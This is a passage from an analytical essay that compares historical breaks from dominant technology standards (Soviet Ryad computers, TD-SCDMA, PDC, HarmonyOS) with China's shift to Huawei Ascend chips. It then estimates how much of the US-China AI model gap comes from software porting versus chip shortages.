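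Davis and Goodman's *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978) calls the bloc's Ryad computers effectively a reverse engineering of IBM's System/360. The engineers designed their own circuits to accept IBM's instructions, much as a chipmaker today might build a chip that accepts CUDA code. The machines were only partly compatible with IBM software. According to the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980), the East German ES-1040 ran an unmodified IBM operating system without trouble, but Hungarian engineers failed to run an IBM program on the smaller ES-1020.

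Copying did not make the project quick or cheap. Moscow had planned to start series production in 1970, but the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) judged the programme at least three years late. It compared the prices of two models with those of their rough IBM counterparts, using the official exchange rate:

| ES model | Price | IBM counterpart | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| ES-1030 | $1.24 million | 360-40 | $250,000 |
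| ES-1050 | $4.83 million | 360-65 | $1.7 million |

The CIA blamed the high cost of building prototypes. Soviet customers also had a domestic alternative in the older Minsk-32, which did about as much work as an ES-1020 for little more than half the price. A factory with a few working programs for its Minsk had no good reason to switch. The Soviet Union had apparently hoped to make 3,000 to 5,000 ES machines a year by 1975, but Soviet and Bulgarian factories made 1,025 in total from 1970 to 1975.

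Output then grew, and by 1979 ES machines made up about 72% of Soviet computers, according to Przhijalkovskiy's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*. He helped design them and is proud of the programme, but is frank about its faults. Users received six programming languages and operating systems compatible with most large Western computers, far more than any earlier Soviet machine had offered.

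Much of the inherited software nevertheless went unused. Goodman found that computers arrived with little more than half the planned memory, that too few people knew how to adapt the programs, and that some programs did not suit Soviet enterprises. Service was also poor, and a replacement part that an American customer would get within days could take a year. One institute in Uzbekistan ran its machines for three hours a day instead of the standard fifteen, partly because its ES-1020 overheated in a room without air conditioning. IBM's engineers helped its American customers, as Huawei's engineers now help its largest customers.

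The gap in hardware also widened. In 1980 the CIA estimated that the Soviet bloc had been about seven years behind the West in the mid-1970s. It forecast that in the late 1980s the bloc would be using machines comparable to Western ones from the early 1970s, a lag of about fifteen years. Compatible software could not prevent this, because most of the problems were in the chips.

The Polish ES-1032 computer is unusually good evidence for this because it had the same architecture as the Soviet ES machines, but its designers used a full set of Texas Instruments chips. Soviet equivalents of those chips were about half as good, and the denser types had no Soviet equivalent.

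| | Polish ES-1032 | Soviet ES-1033 |
|---|---|---|
| Development finished | 1974 | 1976 |
| Operations per second | 180,000 | 200,000 |
| Cabinets for processor, memory and channels | 1 | 3 |
| Power supply | 23 kVA | 40 kVA |

The Polish team also used better memory and circuit boards, so the chips don't explain the whole difference. Still, the machines had the same architecture, and the better components gave nearly the same speed in a third of the cabinets two years earlier. The Soviet military forbade foreign components that had no Soviet equivalent, so Soviet designers could not follow the Polish example.

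The problem continued in the 1980s. IBM, Amdahl, Fujitsu and Hitachi were using large gate-array chips in their computers by 1984. The first ES computer with experimental chips of this kind appeared in 1988, but the factory chosen to produce it refused, saying it lacked the money and equipment. According to Przhijalkovskiy, it only became really possible to make a later version of these chips in 1993 or 1994.

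Some Russian historians regard the decision to copy IBM as the mistake that ended original Soviet computer design. It surely took engineers away from other projects, and nobody can know what those would have achieved. But the gap was already growing before 1967, and a better architecture would still have needed better chips. Amdahl, Fujitsu and Hitachi also built IBM-compatible computers, and Goodman thought the Japanese had used this strategy most successfully. They had good components and had to satisfy paying customers.

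The ES programme ended when the Soviet economy that funded it collapsed. Soviet and Bulgarian factories had made 16,919 ES computers by the time production stopped in the 1990s. About 1,500 users then replaced theirs with cheap second-hand IBM machines, and about 100 bought newer IBM mainframes. Former ES engineers founded companies that moved the old programs to the IBM machines. Switching was easier because ES computers were compatible with IBM's, which was also how they had been able to run American software.

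### China's own 3G standard

A mobile phone works only if it uses the same radio standard as the network. By 2000, two standards developed outside China, WCDMA and CDMA2000, were set to dominate the third generation (3G). China chose to develop a third, TD-SCDMA, partly to reduce the licence fees its manufacturers paid to foreign patent holders. Under TD-SCDMA, phones and base stations take turns transmitting on one frequency, whereas WCDMA and CDMA2000 use a separate frequency for each direction.

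The first consequence was delay. China Mobile, the country's largest operator, had hoped to start 3G service in 2004. *China's 3G plans* (2007) records that China still had no 3G service in June 2007, while more than 450 million people used it in 134 other countries. The government postponed the licences several times while TD-SCDMA, the Chinese standard, was still unready, and issued them in January 2009. China Mobile had to use TD-SCDMA, while its smaller rivals China Unicom and China Telecom received licences for foreign standards. The delay of about five years therefore affected all three companies, including the two that never used TD-SCDMA.

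China Mobile then struggled to find phones for its network, Weinland recalls in an article on the later move to 4G. Manufacturers could sell a WCDMA phone in dozens of countries but a TD-SCDMA phone in only one. Apple's iPhone reached China Unicom in 2009 and China Mobile only in 2014. By November 2011 China Mobile had 40% of China's 118 million 3G subscribers, or about 47 million, according to *China Mobile Pays a Price for Being First*. It had about two thirds of all Chinese mobile customers. Even the 40% overstates the network's success, because many of its 3G customers also had fixed-line handsets that used no data.

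Caixin's *China Mobile's Dead End on the 3G Highway* (2014) estimates that the company spent a total of 200 billion yuan (about $32 billion) on TD-SCDMA, including 188 billion yuan on the network itself. Any 3G network would have been expensive, so only part of this was the cost of using a separate standard.

The next generation of networks gave China Mobile a way to move off TD-SCDMA. The international 4G standard, LTE, came in two versions. One sends and receives on separate frequencies, and the other, TD-LTE, uses the same frequency for both. *China Telecom has a greater 3G burden than China Mobile* reported that China Mobile was already planning for LTE in 2009, when it had barely opened its 3G network. An industry observer quoted by Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online journal, said the company wanted to get out of TD-SCDMA "as soon as possible". Operators abroad also adopted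 TD-LTE, and manufacturers could put both versions into one phone. China Mobile launched its 4G service in December 2013 and had about 90 million 4G customers a year later.

TD-SCDMA gave Chinese companies experience with shared frequencies, engineers who knew the method and a reason to help write the 4G standard. Supporters can fairly count these as returns on the 200 billion yuan. But the Swedish company Ericsson had demonstrated the shared-frequency version of LTE in January 2008, a year before China issued its 3G licences. China might therefore have had a similar 4G network without TD-SCDMA, though probably with less influence over the standard.

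The 4G standard also removed much of the reason for a separate Chinese 3G. Karlsson notes in *China's choice*, an Ericsson company history, that all three Chinese operators were building their 3G networks with LTE in mind. Marukawa (2014) argues more generally that wars over high-tech standards are losing importance. In mobile phones, one reason is that a single chip can now support several radio standards, so buyers no longer have to choose one.

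### Japan's isolated phone makers

Japan settled on its own digital standard for second-generation mobile phones, PDC (Personal Digital Cellular), in 1991, while European operators were introducing GSM. PDC suited Japanese cities, where many calls had to share little radio spectrum. It fitted three calls into a 25-kilohertz channel, or about 8 kilohertz per call, while GSM fitted eight into 200 kilohertz, or 25 kilohertz per call. NTT DoCoMo, Japan's largest operator, opened its PDC network in 1993.

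Customers in Japan lost little from the split. In 1999 DoCoMo introduced i-mode, which put e-mail, news and banking on ordinary phones years before most Europeans had anything like it. Japan's PDC standard had almost 80 million subscribers at its peak, enough to pay for excellent phones. But other countries did not use PDC, so Japanese manufacturers could not sell these phones abroad. Nokia, Ericsson and Motorola could spread the cost of developing a GSM phone over many more customers. Japanese commentators later compared their country's phones to the animals of the Galápagos Islands, which evolved isolated from outside competition.

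Japan returned to a shared international standard early. DoCoMo helped develop WCDMA and opened the first commercial network to use it in October 2001, although some details initially differed from the final international standard. It switched off PDC in March 2012. By then the radio standard had long stopped being the main obstacle for Japanese manufacturers. They were used to building phones to suit Japanese operators, which bought the phones and resold them, and they had few sales networks abroad. After Apple brought the iPhone to Japan in 2008, they lost customers at home too. Mitsubishi Electric stopped making phones that year, and NEC and Panasonic gave up consumer smartphones in 2013.

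PDC therefore harmed exports much more than it harmed technology. A bloc that only wants good products for its own use might accept the lost exports, but a manufacturer that needs foreign sales to fund its next generation of products can't do so for long.

### HarmonyOS and the loss of Google

The American blacklisting of May 2019 forced Huawei to leave a dominant standard, because Google could no longer supply its apps for new Huawei phones. Huawei could still use the open-source core of Android, the operating system on most of the world's smartphones, but without Google's app store, maps or e-mail. It announced its own system, HarmonyOS, in August 2019 and brought it to phones in June 2021.

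Huawei's sales figures help to separate the effects of losing software from those of losing chips, because the two losses came more than a year apart. Huawei shipped 206 million phones in 2018 and 241 million in 2019, according to IDC. Customers in China, where Google's services were already unavailable, bought more of them, which made up for weaker sales abroad. In September 2020, new American rules stopped TSMC from making Huawei's phone chips. In 2021 Huawei shipped about 35 million phones.

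Huawei's 2019 figures understate the effect of losing Google's apps, because its older models kept them. The later decline overstates the effect of losing chips, because Huawei also sold its cheaper brand, Honor, in November 2020 and stopped counting Honor's phones in its total. Even so, Huawei's phone business in China survived the loss of Google's apps, but most of it disappeared after the company lost its chip supply. It recovered after August 2023, when Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made in China by SMIC.

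The early phone versions of Huawei's HarmonyOS ran Android apps, so customers who switched gave up very little and developers did not have to rewrite anything. By the first quarter of 2024, HarmonyOS ran on 17% of new smartphones sold in China and Apple's iOS on 16%, according to the market research firm Counterpoint. In October 2024, Huawei released a version that no longer ran Android apps directly. It started with about 15,000 native apps and small services, compared with the millions available for Android. Developers have since offered converters that run some Android apps inside the new system.

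Huawei first attracted customers by keeping its phones compatible with Android apps, then dropped compatibility once developers had a reason to write apps for those customers. Farrell and Saloner's theory may explain why the order matters, since few people would have wanted to be the first to buy a phone with no apps. Outside China, where customers expect Google's services, Huawei continued to sell phones with an Android-based system.

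### Home markets, compatibility and hardware

| Case | Home market | Compatibility with the leader | Follower's hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES computers | Soviet bloc | Copied | Fell further behind | Many users moved to IBM |
| TD-SCDMA | China | Given up in 3G, regained in 4G | Few phones at first, later plentiful | Joined the world standard |
| PDC | Japan | Given up in 2G, regained in 3G | As good as any | Network rejoined, many makers failed |
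| HarmonyOS | China | Copied, then given up | Collapsed in 2020, partly recovered | Large share at home, little abroad |

In all four cases, a protected or loyal home market kept the separate system alive. Soviet planners assigned computers to their users, Beijing assigned TD-SCDMA to its largest operator, and Japanese and Chinese customers bought phones that few foreigners wanted. None of the four systems won many customers outside its home bloc. China's size made its split easier to sustain than Japan's, but foreign manufacturers were still slow to support TD-SCDMA.

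Compatibility affected the outcome less than one might expect. The Soviet bloc fell further behind even with IBM-compatible computers, while Japan had some of the world's most advanced phones despite giving up compatibility. The quality of the follower's hardware fits the results better, at least for what domestic users could do with the technology. Users of the Soviet bloc's ES computers had IBM's software but slow, unreliable machines, and Huawei's worst losses followed the cut in its chip supply. Good hardware was not enough to sell Japan's phones abroad.

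These four cases suggest that Huawei's decision not to copy CUDA matters less to China's progress than whether SMIC can make enough good chips. But four cases are too few to establish a rule, and these are famous ones, while splits that caused no trouble attract fewer historians.

Both mobile standards converged with those used elsewhere when a new generation of mobile technology arrived. Everyone had to replace equipment anyway, so the cost of switching (C in the condition above) was much lower. AI laboratories get a similar opportunity every year or two, when a new generation of chips forces them to rewrite kernels.

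### Where the comparison with AI fails

A phone's owner has to care about its radio standard, and a Soviet factory had to know whether its computer ran IBM programs. A chatbot user only sends and receives text, and won't notice a switch from Nvidia chips to Ascend if the engineers have done their work well. DeepSeek's customers did not need to learn anything new when the company began serving them from Ascend.

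The network effects in AI chips are therefore mostly among developers. Like David's typist, a CUDA programmer has a skill that is worth more because many employers use the same system. But a country has far fewer kernel engineers than typists or phone owners, and one team's port can serve millions of people. A few companies can also decide to move together, which avoids much of the waiting that Farrell and Saloner describe. Companies that run open models on their own machines are an exception because they have to choose a chip and its software.

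Copying is also easier in AI. To use IBM's programs, Soviet engineers had to reproduce the behaviour of IBM's processors closely. A Chinese laboratory that wants to use a published American method needs only new code for it. AI can write some of that code, whereas typists had to learn a new keyboard layout themselves.

The earlier cases are less reassuring for AI because AI changes faster. Soviet planners could tolerate computers seven years behind IBM's because payrolls and railway timetables did not change much in that time. In AI, a model that was among the best in the world can look mediocre a year later. A five-year delay like the one before China's first 3G licences would be disastrous for an AI laboratory. Even if porting a technique to a different stack takes only six months, competitors may have replaced it by then.

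## How much of the capability gap the stack explains

Six months of porting would do much more harm to a laboratory that is otherwise level with its rivals than to one that is two years behind for other reasons. The leading Chinese laboratories are between these two cases. In most of the careful measurements from 2026, their best models were four to eight months behind the best American ones.

### How far behind Chinese models are

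To compare models that took different tests, Epoch AI calculates a Capabilities Index (ECI). It gives each model a number for ability, a, and each test a difficulty, d, and a slope, s, which is how sharply scores rise with ability. In the usual form of this method, the expected score is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(a − d)))

Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI's index. That average covers models only up to December 2025. Epoch estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the known scores at once. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Because the scores are fitted together, a hard test can still separate two models that both get nearly everything right on an easy one.

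The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a similar method with its own tests. In spring 2026, it put DeepSeek-V4-Pro about eight months behind. Two of its nine tests used questions that developers could not have trained on. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) then judged that model, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, to be about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months.

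Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 narrowed the gap further in July, though estimates of the remaining gap vary. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026) estimated the model's ECI from the first available scores and placed it between two American models released 4.4 and 5.3 months earlier. Fitting trend lines to both countries' models gave a gap of 6.1 months. The same methods gave smaller gaps on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index: 1.2 to 1.6 months by comparison with individual models and 2.9 by trend line. More than half of that index comes from agent tasks and short programming problems, which are Kimi K3's strengths. The newsletter Interconnects put the gap at three to five months, down from six to nine.

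| Chinese model | Measured by | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Best models, 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | 7 on average |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | about 8 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | about 6 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | scaling01, with ECI | 4.4 to 6.1 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | scaling01, with Artificial Analysis | 1.2 to 2.9 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Interconnects | 3 to 5 |

The Chinese model Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which means building the visible part of websites, but it was much weaker than the best American models at hacking. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cited the coding results as evidence that China had caught up. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, made a similar argument, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces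 AI gap with U.S.* In a joint British and American government test of hacking, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5.

The gap looks smaller still when measured in per cent. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7% in the spring, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported about 3% in October. Such figures depend heavily on the test, so the gap in months is a better guide. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on a well-known set of science questions and Anthropic's Mythos Preview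 scored 92.9%. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%.

Unreleased models make even the lag in months uncertain. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organizations, and its own staff had been using it since February 24. Based on trend lines, scaling01 expected Chinese models to match it in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement, or at the end of 2026 if Moonshot kept up its faster pace. According to scaling01, OpenAI and Anthropic were probably holding back other strong models too. Chinese laboratories presumably also have unreleased models, but the known cases suggest that the true lag is longer than the lag between released models.

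All the estimates in months date from July or earlier, and both sides have released better models since. Ahmed (2026) warned in late November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that the gap could reach nine months because of export controls, immature chip stacks and a crackdown on distillation.

### What a porting lag does to a training run

A simple model can put software delays and chip shortages on the same scale. The arithmetic that a laboratory gets out of a training run is

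useful compute = chips × peak speed × MFU × productive share × days

A porting lag changes none of these terms, but it leaves the laboratory working with older methods. If better methods let developers reach the same result with g times less compute each year, a lag of t months multiplies the value of the compute by

g^(−t/12)

With g = 3 and t = 4, the factor is 3^(−1/3) = 0.69, so a 100-day run achieves as much as a 69-day run with the latest methods.

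The value of g is hard to estimate, but Epoch AI's data give a rough minimum. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Two years later, an updated DeepSeek-V3 scored higher on the index with 3.4 × 10²⁴, about a sixth as many. That is a saving of about 2.5-fold a year, and the real gain was larger because V3 was also the better model.

Other pairs of models give absurd results, though. DeepSeek's R1 came out a month before xAI's Grok 3 and scored slightly higher, although xAI used almost 90 times as much compute. Comparing compute leaves out data quality and the benefit of training on another model's outputs. The value of 3 is therefore an assumption, and the table also shows a slower and a much faster rate.

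| Porting lag | g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 4 months | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 6 months | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

These factors assume that every new method must be ported before use, but data and reinforcement-learning recipes need hardly any porting. If they account for half of yearly progress, measured on a log scale, the factor for a four-month lag with g = 3 is 0.83 instead of 0.69.

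### How many Ascend chips equal one Nvidia chip

In the leaked investor meeting, Liang Wenfeng reportedly equated DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei accelerators with about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series GPUs. Cunningham checked this four-to-one ratio against the hardware and found that it depends on the task. The table compares Nvidia's GB300 with Huawei's Ascend 950DT.

| What is compared | Ascend 950DTs needed to match one GB300 |
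|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | about 2 |
| Inference | 2.9 to 3.3 |
| Arithmetic speed on paper | about 5 |
| Training | 8 to 10 |

Inference depends heavily on memory, where Huawei is closest, so Liang's ratio is reasonable for inference and even a little pessimistic. In training, the Ascend chip does worse than its arithmetic speed suggests. Dividing 8 and 10 by 5 leaves a factor of 1.6 to 2 for everything other than the chip's peak speed, including kernels, communication and failures. Cunningham's training ratio already accounts for lost time and an MFU of about 30% on Ascend, so multiplying it by the MFU again would count the same loss twice.

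A larger hardware gap would leave a smaller factor for the rest. Epoch AI puts the hardware gap at 6.75 on paper, which would leave only 1.2 to 1.5. But Epoch compares the chips in 4-bit arithmetic, and laboratories do most of their training in 8 or 16 bits, so five is probably a better figure for the hardware gap.

Cunningham also estimates how long it would take to pre-train a model like Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion for each token. Moonshot has not said how much text it used, so Cunningham assumes 35 trillion tokens, the same as LongCat-2.0, which gives about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. The run would take about 49 days on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs, or 33 to 146 days with a different MFU or failure rate. The same number of GB300s could finish in about five days.

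Those durations can be converted back into utilisation. The 950DT performs about 1,000 trillion FP8 operations per second, so its 16-bit speed should be about 500 trillion. Nvidia's B300, the GPU in the GB300, reaches 2,500 trillion at 16-bit precision.

Ascend: 2.4 × 10²⁵ ÷ (50,000 × 5 × 10¹⁴ × 49 × 86,400) ≈ 23%

Nvidia: 2.4 × 10²⁵ ÷ (50,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 5 × 86,400) ≈ 44%

The Ascend figure matches an MFU of 30% and a productive share of about 75%. The Nvidia figure is high for a mixture-of-experts model, and Cunningham calls the five days theoretical. A real GB300 run would probably take somewhat longer, which would reduce the factor of two.

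The split of the extra 44 days between hardware and software depends on which is counted first. Slower chips alone would stretch the run from five days to 25, and lower utilisation would then add another 24. If lower utilisation is counted first, it adds only five days and slower chips add 39. The slowdown factors, five for chips and two for utilisation, are the same in either order, so they are a safer way to compare the causes.

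Software accounts for only part of the factor of two. Slow links and unreliable chips also lower MFU, and better code can't fully make up for either. On the other hand, Huawei's own engineers reached 30% only after tuning the Pangu run, which had started at 18.9%. A laboratory that stayed at 18.9% would need 78 days for the Kimi K3 run instead of 49.

### The shortage of chips

Cunningham's comparison assumes that both sides have 50,000 chips, which overstates China's position. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million chips in 2026, roughly a quarter as many as Nvidia. Adjusted for speed, Huawei's output equals 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's equals 23 million. Even at the end of Epoch's range most favourable to Huawei, it would produce only 6% as much computing power as Nvidia.

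Few of Huawei's chips are well suited to training. Half are the cheaper 950PR, which Huawei designed for processing prompts and which probably uses slower memory to avoid a shortage of the fast kind. Another 430,000 are older 910Cs, which use foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled. The remaining 320,000 or so are 950DTs. Cunningham thinks a laboratory would need 50,000 to 100,000 950-class chips for much of a year to develop a model like Kimi K3, including the experiments before the final run. One year's 950DTs could supply three to six such projects, if nobody used any of them to serve customers.

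Fast memory is the main bottleneck. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, predicted that Huawei would make fewer Ascend chips in 2026 than the 805,000 they counted for 2025, because Chinese factories could supply memory for only 250,000 to 300,000. If Epoch is right, their total was too low because Huawei found other kinds of memory. But Epoch's figure for Ascend chips with fast Chinese-made memory is 240,000, so the two forecasts roughly agree on the chips that matter most for training.

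Chinese companies also describe their problem as a lack of computing power. After the November 2026 rule on rented chips, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that reduced access could delay a future generation of its Hunyuan model, and that "it sets everyone back in China". Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said a day later that the company might scale back its data-centre plans. Kok and colleagues cite the Maybank analyst Benjamin Ho, who expects start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax to suffer most, since they may have to rent chips from their larger rivals. Buyers already wait more than a year for the latest Chinese chips, longer than any published estimate of how long a port takes.

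MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, likewise blamed limited computing power for M4's weaknesses. According to Chi and Xu, he claims that redesigning the model and its use of memory raised M4's efficiency 55-fold within two months.

None of these executives named software as the main obstacle. That is only weak evidence, because a company that blames Washington for a delay doesn't have to admit that its own engineers are struggling, and few Chinese executives would want to criticize Huawei's software in public. But it fits the production figures.

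### From lost compute to months behind

To compare these causes with the measured lag, the factors have to be converted into months. That requires an estimate of how fast the frontier moves. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Grok 3 in February 2025, the compute in the largest runs in Epoch AI's data grew about 17-fold, or roughly fourfold a year. If methods also improve threefold a year, the two together grow twelvefold, and a disadvantage of factor F costs

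months behind = 12 × ln F ÷ ln 12

The table applies this to an imaginary China that has only Ascend chips, all as good as the 950DT.

| Cause | Factor | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Slower chips | 5 | 7.8 |
| Fewer chips | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| Kernels, communication and failures | 1.6 to 2 | 2.3 to 3.3 |
| Porting lag of four months | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The four-month porting lag adds less than two months to the gap because it delays only methods, while the laboratory's supply of chips keeps growing. Together, the last two rows account for four to five of the roughly 19 months, or about a quarter. This overstates software's share, since the third row also includes slow links and broken chips. If software causes half of that row, and only half of new methods need porting, software's share falls to between 11% and 14%.

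Changing g and t affects the result, but not enough to make software the larger cause. With a one-month lag and g = 2, the last two rows account for 15 to 20% of the total. With a six-month lag and g = 10, they account for at most 38%.

The hardware share will probably grow. Epoch expects Nvidia's lead in speed per chip to widen from about 7 times to 17.5 times in 2027, while Huawei's software should improve as more laboratories use it and report its faults. By the formula, the wider lead alone would lengthen the delay caused by slower chips from about nine months to 14.

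In reality, China is not nearly so far behind, mainly because it still has Nvidia chips. Two estimates from Kok and colleagues give a rough figure for its computing power. If Chinese companies could rent the equivalent of a million H100s abroad, and this is about 30% of their total, the total is about 3.3 million H100s, a seventh of what Nvidia makes in 2026 alone. By the formula, a sevenfold gap in computing power corresponds to a lag of more than nine months.

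That is already longer than the measured lag, even without counting software. The model must therefore leave out something that helps Chinese laboratories, most likely published American research, distillation and designs that save computing power. American companies also use many of their chips to serve customers. The model is too crude to divide the lag of four to eight months exactly among its causes, but it can explain why Chinese models are behind without a large software effect.

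Direct evidence on individual models points the same way, except for DeepSeek's V4. Moonshot AI appears to have kept its Nvidia chips for its most important training, so porting can explain very little of Kimi K3's lag. But if DeepSeek did hold V4 back for almost three months to prepare it for Ascend, the stack accounts for up to three months of the eight-month lag that CAISI measured. DeepSeek chose this delay, and could have released V4 for Nvidia chips first.

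### Fewer experiments

The table treats software as a fixed loss on each training run. Poor software could do more harm by slowing research, since a laboratory that spends its time dealing with crashes and missing kernels tries fewer ideas, and its methods fall further behind every year.

Suppose a researcher with Nvidia chips needs two days to code an experiment and five to run it, which allows 52 experiments a year. On an equally fast Ascend cluster, debugging extends the coding time to five days, so the researcher completes 36 or 37 experiments a year, about 30% fewer. If progress in methods depends entirely on the laboratory's own experiments, annual progress falls from 3-fold to 3^0.7 = 2.2-fold. By the formula above, the laboratory loses another 1.6 months every year. After three years, it has lost almost five months this way, as much as from all the software effects in the table.

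A real laboratory would lose less than this, because it also learns from others. If half of its progress comes from published or copied methods, it loses 0.8 months a year. It can also run experiments on any Nvidia chips it has. AI tools may shorten the debugging. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 is one of the two best models on KernelBench, a test of writing fast GPU kernels. However, Ascend kernels are harder for AI to write.

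The shortage of chips also reduces the number of experiments, and by more than extra debugging does. With a fifth of the computing power and no extra debugging, each run takes 25 days, and the researcher can complete only 13 or 14 experiments a year instead of 52. Adding three days of debugging to each experiment lowers the total only to 12. Laboratories can run smaller experiments to fit the chips they have, but these are a less reliable guide to how a method will work in a large model.

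This example leaves out the risk that a large run fails altogether, which is the strongest argument for a bigger software effect. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that using Huawei's chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next generation of models, which fits the reports about R2. DeepSeek hasn't said how much time it lost. If it was six months, that one failed attempt set DeepSeek back more than all the software effects in the table. Patel and colleagues also argued that R2 and V4 would already have been finished if China had been able to make enough chips, so even they did not blame Huawei's software alone. The training of V5 should show whether such failures stop once a developer has learned a new stack.
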